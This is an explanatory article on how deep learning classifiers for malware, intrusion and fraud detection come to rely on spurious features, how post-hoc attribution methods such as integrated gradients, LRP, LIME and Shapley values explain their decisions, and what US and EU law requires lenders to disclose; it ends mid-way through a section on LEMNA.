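# Interpretability of Deep Learning Classifiers in Security and Finance, and Their Reliance on Spurious Features

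## Classifiers, spurious features and methods of explanation

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class. In computer security, classifiers sort programs into malicious and benign ones, and network connections into attacks and ordinary traffic. In finance, they flag payments that may be fraudulent or part of a money-laundering scheme. Many of the newer classifiers are deep neural networks, which often score close to perfectly on research benchmarks but output no explanation of their decisions. Research on their interpretability asks which properties of an input determine a decision. One practical motive for this research is that classifiers with excellent scores have repeatedly turned out to rely on something unrelated to malice or fraud, such as the store an app came from or the day the traffic was recorded.

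### How a detector learns from examples

Developers begin with a collection of examples and attach a label y to each one, say 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. They describe each example by d features, which are measurable properties that the model can use. For an Android app, these might be the permissions it requests and the network addresses in its code. The model f computes a score from the features x = (x₁, …, x_d) by means of parameters θ, and training is a search for the parameters that make the average error on the n examples as small as possible:

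$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y^{(k)}\big)$$

The loss ℓ is large when the score is far from the label. The developers then choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm, and measure its performance on examples kept out of training. These examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so any peculiarity of the collection appears in both.

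Any feature that lowers the average loss can gain influence, even if it is not part of the behaviour the developers want to detect, because the formula contains no term for malice.

An analyst would at least be able to see a linear model relying on a spurious feature, because the score is a sum of weights times feature values and a large weight on an odd feature stands out. A deep network passes the features through several layers of artificial neurons, and what a given weight contributes depends on which other neurons are active, and so on the rest of the input. Even a fairly small network is too complex to inspect weight by weight. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt an Android malware detector with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, which has 40,000 weights between those two layers alone. They also describe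 obstacles in other architectures. A convolutional network pools neighbouring parts of the input, and an analyst would have to undo the pooling. A recurrent network reads its input as a sequence, so the relevance of one item depends on the items before it. Warnecke and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to decode a network's whole decision process, and most of the methods in use explain one decision at a time.

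### How spurious features enter the data

An intrusion detector is a classifier that checks network traffic for attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical detector whose training data contain many attacks from a single region of the network. The model may learn to recognise that region's IP addresses instead of the attacks themselves. It would then do well on test data from the same recorded traffic, but in use it would miss attacks from other addresses and flag harmless traffic from that region.

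The address here is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the available data but is not part of the behaviour the classifier is meant to detect. The rule "raise an alarm if the address lies in this range" is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the benchmark but fails when the correlation is absent. The concentration of attacks in one range is an *artefact*, a difference between the classes that comes from how people collected, labelled or processed the data.

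Real datasets come close to the imagined one. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) audited a benchmark of 3.6 million flows (records that summarise a network connection) from a testbed of internet-connected devices. In six of its seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack flows came from one machine. The different attacks also ran one after another in separate time windows. Roy and Minu then trained LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, on several sets of features, without splitting any recorded attack session between the training and test data. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign traffic. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found).

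With addresses, ports, protocol fields and traffic statistics, LightGBM reached 88.4%. Without the addresses it reached 88.1%, so the most conspicuous artefact in the data made almost no difference. Timestamps had a much larger effect, and adding them in raw form to traffic statistics alone raised LightGBM's result from 92.6% to 99.3%. A small deep network on the same data got worse with timestamps, falling from 92.6% to 84.1%, with wide variation between runs. It seems that one cannot infer from an artefact in the data that a particular model uses it, so this has to be tested separately.

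Spurious features often enter a dataset through sampling. Researchers often take their malicious examples from one source and their benign examples from another, so any difference between the sources also separates the classes. Arp and colleagues found this in Android data, where much of the malware comes from Chinese app markets and most benign apps come from Google's store. They distinguish this sampling bias from confounding, in which an outside factor happens to correlate with the class and affects the features. Many statistical corrections for sampling bias require each example's probability of being sampled, which security researchers rarely know.

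Labels also cause problems. Reliable labels are scarce, so researchers use heuristics such as the verdicts collected by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. These verdicts are not always consistent, and a heuristic may even build an artefact into the labels. Roy and Minu cite audits of older intrusion datasets whose labels depended on the attacker's IP address and the time of recording. A model that learns the address then reproduces the labelling rule, and its predictions are scored as correct in testing.

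Preprocessing can remove the information a classifier needs while keeping spurious features. Arp and colleagues describe a vulnerability detector whose preprocessing cuts code to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders. This can remove the size of a memory buffer, without which nobody could tell whether the code overflows it. A model that still classifies such code correctly is relying on some other cue.

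Because real attacks are hard to record, many datasets contain simulated ones, which tend to be conspicuous. Arp and colleagues examined a simulated infection with the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. They noticed that all benign traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, and that simply counting packets was enough to detect it.

### Spurious for which purpose?

Arp and colleagues stress that a correlation may be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another. They recommend that developers state the detector's objective in advance and then check whether the learned correlations comply with it. The IP range, for example, is a good feature for a filter that has to block one known group of attackers for the next week, but the same correlation in the same data is spurious for a detector that must recognise an attack from anywhere. Similarly, the store an app came from might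 help a team decide which apps to review first, but a detector of malicious behaviour that relies on it will penalise honest developers who sell through third-party stores.

Machine-learning researchers use "spurious" in different senses. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), which studies how publications use the word, distinguishes four. A correlation may count as spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it does not generalise to unseen data, because a human would not use it, or because it is harmful. Arp and colleagues mean irrelevance, since they speak of artefacts "unrelated to the security problem". Others combine irrelevance and poor generalisation. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of encrypted traffic, describes shortcuts as non-causal signals and adds that models relying on them generalise poorly when conditions change.

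Features that predict well on new data are usually relevant to the classifier's stated purpose, but not always. If attackers favoured one hosting company for years, its addresses would keep predicting attacks in new data without being part of what an attack does. Ordinary tests on new data would not expose such a feature, which could be identified only by comparing it with the classifier's stated purpose.

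Even when a classifier's purpose is clear, it can be hard to tell which features are spurious. When Roy and Minu removed the contextual features and kept only traffic statistics, recall for DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its controller through domain-name lookups, fell from 27.8% to zero. Some of the removed features probably identified the testbed, but others may have been the only evidence of the attack in the flow records.

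### How common the problem is

The best-known count comes from Arp and colleagues, who checked 30 papers for ten pitfalls. The papers came from the four leading security conferences and were published over about ten years. Arp and colleagues first circulated the survey in 2020 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter version that covers the same 30 papers, so it adds no new evidence.

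| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers in which it is fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real distribution | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would be unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | Artefacts unrelated to the security problem separate the classes | 20% |
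| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend indirectly on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The evaluation lacks a fair comparison with other methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measures do not fit the application, for example when attacks are rare | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare the positive class is | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The authors test only in the laboratory and do not discuss practical limits | 47% |
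| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself | 17% |

Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls.

The 20% for spurious correlations amounts to six papers and is best read as a minimum, because the two reviewers who assessed each paper gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. When a paper included no attempt to explain its model's decisions, the reviewers often could not tell whether the model relied on artefacts, and recorded the case as "unclear from text". The sample is also small, and the reviewers picked it by hand as representative of the field. They agreed well with one another before settling their disputes (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.832, above the customary threshold of 0.8). Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 researchers whose papers had been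 reviewed. Of these, 49 replied, and their agreement with the findings averaged 63%.

In a later survey, *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that either apply large language models, the models behind chatbots, to security tasks or study the security of the models themselves. They counted spurious correlations as a problem in 22 papers (31%), a higher share than Arp and colleagues reported, though the two figures are not comparable. They judged the problem present in four of the 22, partly present in one and "likely present" in 17, a label they used when they had no explicit evidence. Only two of the 22 papers discussed the issue. In both surveys, it was difficult to tell from a published paper what a model had learned.

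### Methods of explanation

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's decision that a separate method produces afterward. The most common type is an *attribution*, which gives each feature a number rᵢ for its contribution to one decision. Some methods require access to the model's parameters (white-box access), while others require only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs (black-box access).

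The simplest white-box method takes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature:

$$r_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A common variant of the gradient method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Both methods have a known defect, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x increases from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so each method assigns the feature zero importance, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

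Their remedy is *integrated gradients*. The analyst picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features (often all zeros), and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with one variable, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature an attribution of 1, the full change in the score. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, the integrands sum to the derivative of the score along the path, and integrating this derivative gives the total change. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations along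 the path approximate the integral.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works backwards through the network. It starts with the output score as the total relevance and distributes it layer by layer. In the basic rule, neuron i receives from each neuron j in the next layer a share in proportion to what it contributed there:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

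Here xᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A common version adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the rule stable when the contributions nearly cancel. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so part of an explanation may reflect how the network implements the function.

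LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only black-box access. It produces many variants x̃ of the input, for instance by setting features to zero at random, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model g to these outputs, with weights π that depend on how far a variant lies from the original:

$$\arg\min_{g} \sum_{k} \pi_x(\tilde{x}^{(k)}) \big( f(\tilde{x}^{(k)}) - g(\tilde{x}^{(k)}) \big)^2$$

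The coefficients of g serve as the attribution.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The features take the part of the players and the score is the payoff. Let N be the set of all d features and v(S) the score when only the features in the set S are present. Then

$$r_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

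The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the score when feature i is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP for such attributions and ways to estimate them, including a regression like LIME's with a particular choice of weights. For tree ensembles, a later algorithm computes the values exactly and quickly.

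The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard the choice of definition as often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation. One option replaces the absent features with baseline values, which may create inputs that never occur. Another averages the score over real inputs that have the same values for the features still present. The two options agree in general only if the features are independent.

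A *surrogate tree* is a small decision tree trained to imitate a classifier's predictions across many inputs. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which its prediction matches the classifier's. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) used an algorithm called TRUSTEE to train surrogate trees for malware classifiers.

### A worked example

Suppose a malware detector computes

score = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1ab,

where a = 1 if an app sends premium SMS messages, which cost the user money, and b = 1 if it came from a third-party store. An app with both properties scores 1.0, and an app with neither scores 0.

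The gradient at a = b = 1 is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for a and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for b. These add up to 1.1, more than the score, because the joint term 0.1ab is counted in both.

For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, both features rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. At point α, the gradient for a is 0.6 + 0.1α, which integrates to 0.65, and the gradient for b is 0.3 + 0.1α, which integrates to 0.35.

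The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which a and b can be added. Adding a first raises the score from 0 to 0.6. Adding it after b raises the score from 0.3 to 1.0, a change of 0.7, so the average is again 0.65. For b the changes are 0.3 and 0.4, and the average is 0.35. LIME gives the same two numbers if it weights all four combinations of a and b equally, and moves towards 0.7 and 0.4 if it gives more weight to variants close to the input.

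This agreement is partly due to the simplicity of the formula. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), however, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients attribute the entire output to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

An analyst learns from the 0.35 that the detector uses the store and that, under this way of dividing the credit, the store accounts for about a third of this app's score. This matters because, if the alarm threshold were 0.65, an app that sends premium SMS messages would pass if it came from the official store (0.6) but raise an alarm if it came from elsewhere (1.0), even though it behaved the same way.

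If the same app had come from the official store, its score would be 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 lower. This is 0.05 more than the 0.35 credited to b, because both methods credit half of the joint term to a. The 0.35 also depends on the baseline. If the analyst compares the app with a harmless one from the same store (a = 0, b = 1), a receives 0.7 and b receives nothing, although the detector has not changed. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁x₂ and conclude that both answers are valid, since they belong to different comparisons.

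Correlated features cause a further difficulty. A spurious feature is by definition correlated with the label, so it is often correlated with genuine features too. Suppose that in the available data, the apps that send premium SMS messages are exactly those that came from a third-party store. The combination a = 1, b = 0 then never occurs, and the calculation above relies on the detector's score for a kind of app that is absent from the data. If the analyst averages over real apps instead, a and b carry the same information, so they receive equal shares whatever weights the detector gives them.

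The 0.35 describes the detector, not how malware is distributed in the world. Sarpong and Commey stress that an attribution is not in general a causal effect. The detector's formula would be the same whether third-party stores really carry more malware or the researchers simply collected their malware there. To find out which is true, the analyst has to examine how the data were collected. Whether the store should count at all depends on the detector's purpose, which no attribution method takes as an input.

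## Demands for explanation in lending, fraud detection and security work

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give that person specific reasons, whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. Lending has the most detailed law on what counts as an explanation, although many credit scores are simple points systems rather than deep networks. Credit scoring is closely related to fraud detection, but US credit law gives no such general right to a customer whose card payment a fraud detector blocks. In security work, the analyst who has to deal with the alarm is usually the one who wants an explanation.

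### Notices of refusal in US law

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and from Regulation B, which implements it. Congress added the notice requirement in 1976 to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

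The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason, although the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car.

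Suppose a credit model penalises a spurious feature, one that predicts default only because of how the lender collected its data. An accurate notice has to name the feature, but the lender does not have to show in the notice that it is related to repayment. The applicant may find the reason absurd and complain, which is one way a shortcut can be discovered. But each applicant sees only one decision, which is not enough to tell whether the model has a general problem.

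In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB applied these rules to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so opaque that the lender cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand one's own methods is no defence. It added in a footnote that because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". On this reading, a lender could base a notice on LIME or Shapley values only if it could check them against the model, and attributions are not always reliable.

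Lenders often choose from a checklist of common reasons on a sample form. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned them not to tick the closest item if it was not the real reason. If a model rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

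### What remains of the US rules

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

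The duty to give reasons still applies because it rests on the statute and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements about how to read them. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but its summary of the changes in *12 CFR Part 1002* lists none to the notice that applicants receive. In May 2026 it also removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to the government on small-business loans, a requirement separate from the notice.

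Banks still receive advice that follows the logic of the 2023 circular. The ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026) considers a mortgage applicant who is not a permanent resident. The applicant earned enough, but the bank could not determine whether the income would continue. The column says "insufficient income" would be inaccurate under Regulation B and suggests wording about the continuation or stability of income instead.

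The 2026 amendments may nevertheless make a disclosed reason less useful to the applicant. Regulation B used to contain an "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* reports that the CFPB removed the test. Neutral criteria are now banned only if someone designed or applied them as proxies to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people on a protected ground. A model may pick up a spurious feature that correlates with national origin without anyone intending it, and its use is now harder to challenge under ECOA, even if the notice names the feature. Two non-profits and two companies have sued to overturn the amendments. One of the companies, SolasAI, develops software that helps lenders detect and explain bias in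 credit models.

Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado adopted rules in November 2026 for automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about loans. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules require companies to make further disclosures within 30 days of an adverse decision. Consumers can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person review the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The underlying act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

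### Why the main reason depends on the comparison

A lender may know its model completely and still have a choice about which reason to put first. Suppose a score falls by 2 points for every 10 percentage points of available credit that an applicant uses, and rises by 3 points for every year of credit history. With credit use u in per cent and history h in years,

$$\text{score} = 3h - 0.2u$$

An applicant who uses 80% of the available credit and has 2 years of history scores 6 − 16 = −10, below the pass mark of 6. To find out which factor lowered the score more, the lender needs to compare the applicant with a reference applicant who has credit use u′ and history h′. Relative to that reference, the applicant loses 0.2(u − u′) points for credit use and 3(h′ − h) points for history.

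The CFPB's commentary accepts at least two references. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the two groups have these averages:

| Reference group | Average credit use | Average history | Points lost on credit use | Points lost on history | First reason |
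|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 60% | 6 years | 4 | 12 | Short history |
| All applicants | 10% | 6 years | 14 | 12 | Credit use |

Both notices would be accurate. They would disagree even though the model is fully transparent, since all of it fits on one line. A different attribution method would not resolve the disagreement, because for a linear score, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give exactly these numbers when they use the lender's chosen reference as the baseline.

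With only two factors, the lender would probably list both. If the model had thirty factors and the notice had room for four, the choice of reference could determine whether the applicant learns of a given factor, spurious or not.

The order of the reasons is also a poor guide to what the applicant should do. The applicant is 16 points short. Paying off all the debt would reduce credit use to zero and add exactly 16 points, whereas building a long enough history would take more than five years. A lender using the first comparison would list short history first on the notice, although credit use is the only factor the applicant could change soon.

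### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the European Union, the corresponding right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this includes an explanation of an individual decision, because the GDPR mentions such an explanation only in its preamble.

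The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled two of the open questions. In December 2023 it decided case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company might have had to explain anything, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not formally refused the loan.

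The second case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient in 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and a second court had to determine what the company must tell her. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reports that the second court's expert thought CK should receive at least the data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could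 check the information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The applicant in the example above would then be told that their score would have reached the pass mark at a credit use of zero.

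An explanation of this kind avoids the choice of a reference group, but the company must still choose which changes to report. Many different changes may reverse a decision, especially in a deep network with hundreds of inputs. If a credit model relied on a spurious feature, such as the type of phone an applicant used, the explanation would show this only if the company varied that feature. The list the expert drew up in Vienna would have been harder for most customers to understand but would have given someone with the right training more to check.

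Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or competent court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a separate EU proposal on data and privacy law was going through the legislative process in mid-2026, so these rules might still change.

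### The AI Act and its exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Annex III lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, examine their training data for possible biases and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The data requirements are the most relevant to spurious features. Article 86 also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

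The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley reports came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. The postponement covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before the same date.

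A bank may run a credit model and a fraud model with the same architecture on data about the same customers. From December 2027, only the credit model will fall under this entry of Annex III. This difference is based on the models' purposes and does not imply that fraud detectors are less prone to shortcuts. The GDPR still applies to both models where they make significant decisions about people without human involvement.

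### Bank supervisors

A bank's validators and supervisors also have reason to ask how a fraud or money-laundering model works. In the United States, they relied for fifteen years on guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2011-12 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge its assumptions, and to assess whether its design was conceptually sound as well as whether its predictions came true. This gave validators grounds to question a feature that predicted well for no apparent reason.

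The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. They also rescinded a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models other than generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A deep network that classifies payments is therefore within its scope. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* says that the new text sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. The 2011 document was also guidance, so the change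 in legal force is smaller than it may appear, although banks relied heavily on the earlier document.

Supervisors elsewhere face the same difficulty with complex models. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, advises supervisors worldwide. Its paper *Managing explanations* (2025) notes that existing guidance on model risk often treats explainability only implicitly, and that post-hoc methods can be inaccurate or unstable. It recommends that supervisors accept a trade-off in which banks could use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and they manage the risks, for instance by limiting what they use it for. However, the better performance may itself come from a shortcut, in which case the bank would be accepting less explanation in return for an advantage that exists only on its test data.

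### What security analysts ask for

Analysts in a security operations centre, who monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, need to decide quickly whether an alarm deserves attention and what to do about it. Nobody is required to send them a notice explaining the alarm, and a ranking of features by their share in the score may not help with either decision.

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) held semi-structured interviews with 18 practitioners in different security roles. The interviewees generally wanted machine learning to work alongside traditional detection rules, not replace them. They found its output hard to reason about, but they did not always find rules easier to interpret, even though a person can read them.

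The interviewees saw value in explanations for checking a model and understanding a security event, but they described gaps between what existing methods provide and what their later tasks require. Only a few treated robustness against attacks on the model as a key factor in choosing a tool. The study's 18 interviews can show what kinds of need exist but not how common they are. They suggest that explanation was one consideration among several, and that demand for it depended on whether it helped with the interviewees' work.

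For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that practitioners called false came from "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the cause is legitimate activity in that organisation. For example, an administrator's maintenance script might look exactly like an intruder at work. An attribution would point to the features that match the pattern, but the analyst would still have to find out who ran the script and why.

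Rastogi and colleagues (2025) reported stronger demand for explanations in *Too Much to Trust?*, which combined a survey of 248 participants with 24 interviews. Analysts wanted to understand why a decision was made and preferred context to a bare result on a dashboard. They would also accept lower predictive accuracy if a system's explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is understandable, because an analyst can follow up evidence but not a score. It is also risky, because an explanation can seem relevant without accurately describing the model.

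The need for explanation differs from that in lending partly because the purpose is different. A refused applicant needs to know which factors the lender used, even if they are strange. An analyst mostly wants evidence about the event, and may never ask whether the model has learned a shortcut. Developers and validators have the strongest reason to check for this. They need explanations of many decisions, including correct ones, because a shortcut produces correct answers on the benchmark.

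### The case for withholding reasons

People who learn why a system rejected them may change the feature that counted against them. This is one of the aims of lending law, since an applicant who pays off debt usually becomes a better risk. But a fraudster who learns that a bank flags transfers above a certain amount can continue the fraud by splitting the next transfer into smaller ones.

How much disclosure helps an attacker depends on the feature disclosed. In the earlier worked example, a malware author who learned that the detector relied on the store could evade it by publishing in the official one. Learning that it relied on the messages would be less useful, because the author would have to give up the source of income to evade it. Disclosure is especially harmful when a detector relies on a shortcut, since spurious features are often easy to change. This is a reason to keep the explanation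 secret in the short term, but also a reason to remove the shortcut.

Withholding the reasons for a decision gives only partial protection. An attacker who can submit many variants of a program and see the verdicts can work out which features matter, much as LIME does. Malware authors can do this with a copy of an antivirus product. Payment fraudsters may use up a stolen card or an account with each attempt, so withholding reasons probably slows them down more than it does malware authors.

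The law sometimes permits or requires institutions to withhold information from customers. Under Regulation B, refusing to authorise a payment at the point of sale is generally not an "adverse action", so the bank does not have to give reasons. US banks must not tell customers that they have reported a suspicious transaction to the authorities. The GDPR lets member states restrict the right of access to prevent and detect crime, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

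These exceptions do not cover everything a bank might call fraud prevention. If a lender rejects a loan application because a fraud model flagged it, the applicant has still been refused credit, and the CFPB commentary requires the lender to disclose any factor that led to an automatic denial. The lender only has to name the factor, not the threshold or how the factor affected the score.

Secrecy harms honest customers, who cannot contest a reason they never hear. If a bank's detector blocks payments because of a spurious feature, the affected customers are the most likely to notice a problem, but they have little information about its cause. The procedure that the Court of Justice prescribed for trade secrets would also suit this situation. The company gives the full information to an authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The danger of informing an adversary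 does not justify withholding information from a bank's own validators or its supervisor, though what they can find depends on their access to the model and its data.

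## Android and PDF malware detectors

Even with full access to a malware detector, a validator needs to know whether an explanation of it is correct. Most attribution methods come from image recognition, where highlighting a slightly wrong area does little harm. In program code, an analyst can be seriously misled if the wrong instruction is highlighted. Warnecke and colleagues therefore compared six methods on four deep networks from the security literature, then read the explanations to see what the networks had learned.

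Three of the networks detect malware, and the other searches source code for vulnerabilities. Drebin+, the Android detector with two hidden layers described earlier, classifies apps by the permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses in their files. Warnecke and colleagues trained and tested it on 129,013 apps. Mimicus+ has a similar architecture and classifies PDF documents by 135 properties, such as whether they contain JavaScript. It was 99.4% accurate on a dataset of 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious documents. DAMD is a convolutional network that reads an Android app's raw instructions, of which there can be more than 500,000. Its dataset had only 2,123 apps.

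The six methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA.

### LEMNA

LIME assumes that a classifier's score is roughly linear near the input and treats the features as independent. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argued that both assumptions often fail in security, for instance because the meaning of a byte of code depends on the bytes next to it. Their method creates random variants of the input as LIME does, but it fits a weighted sum of K linear models to the classifier's outputs:

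$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k (\beta_k \cdot x + \epsilon_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=2}^{d} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

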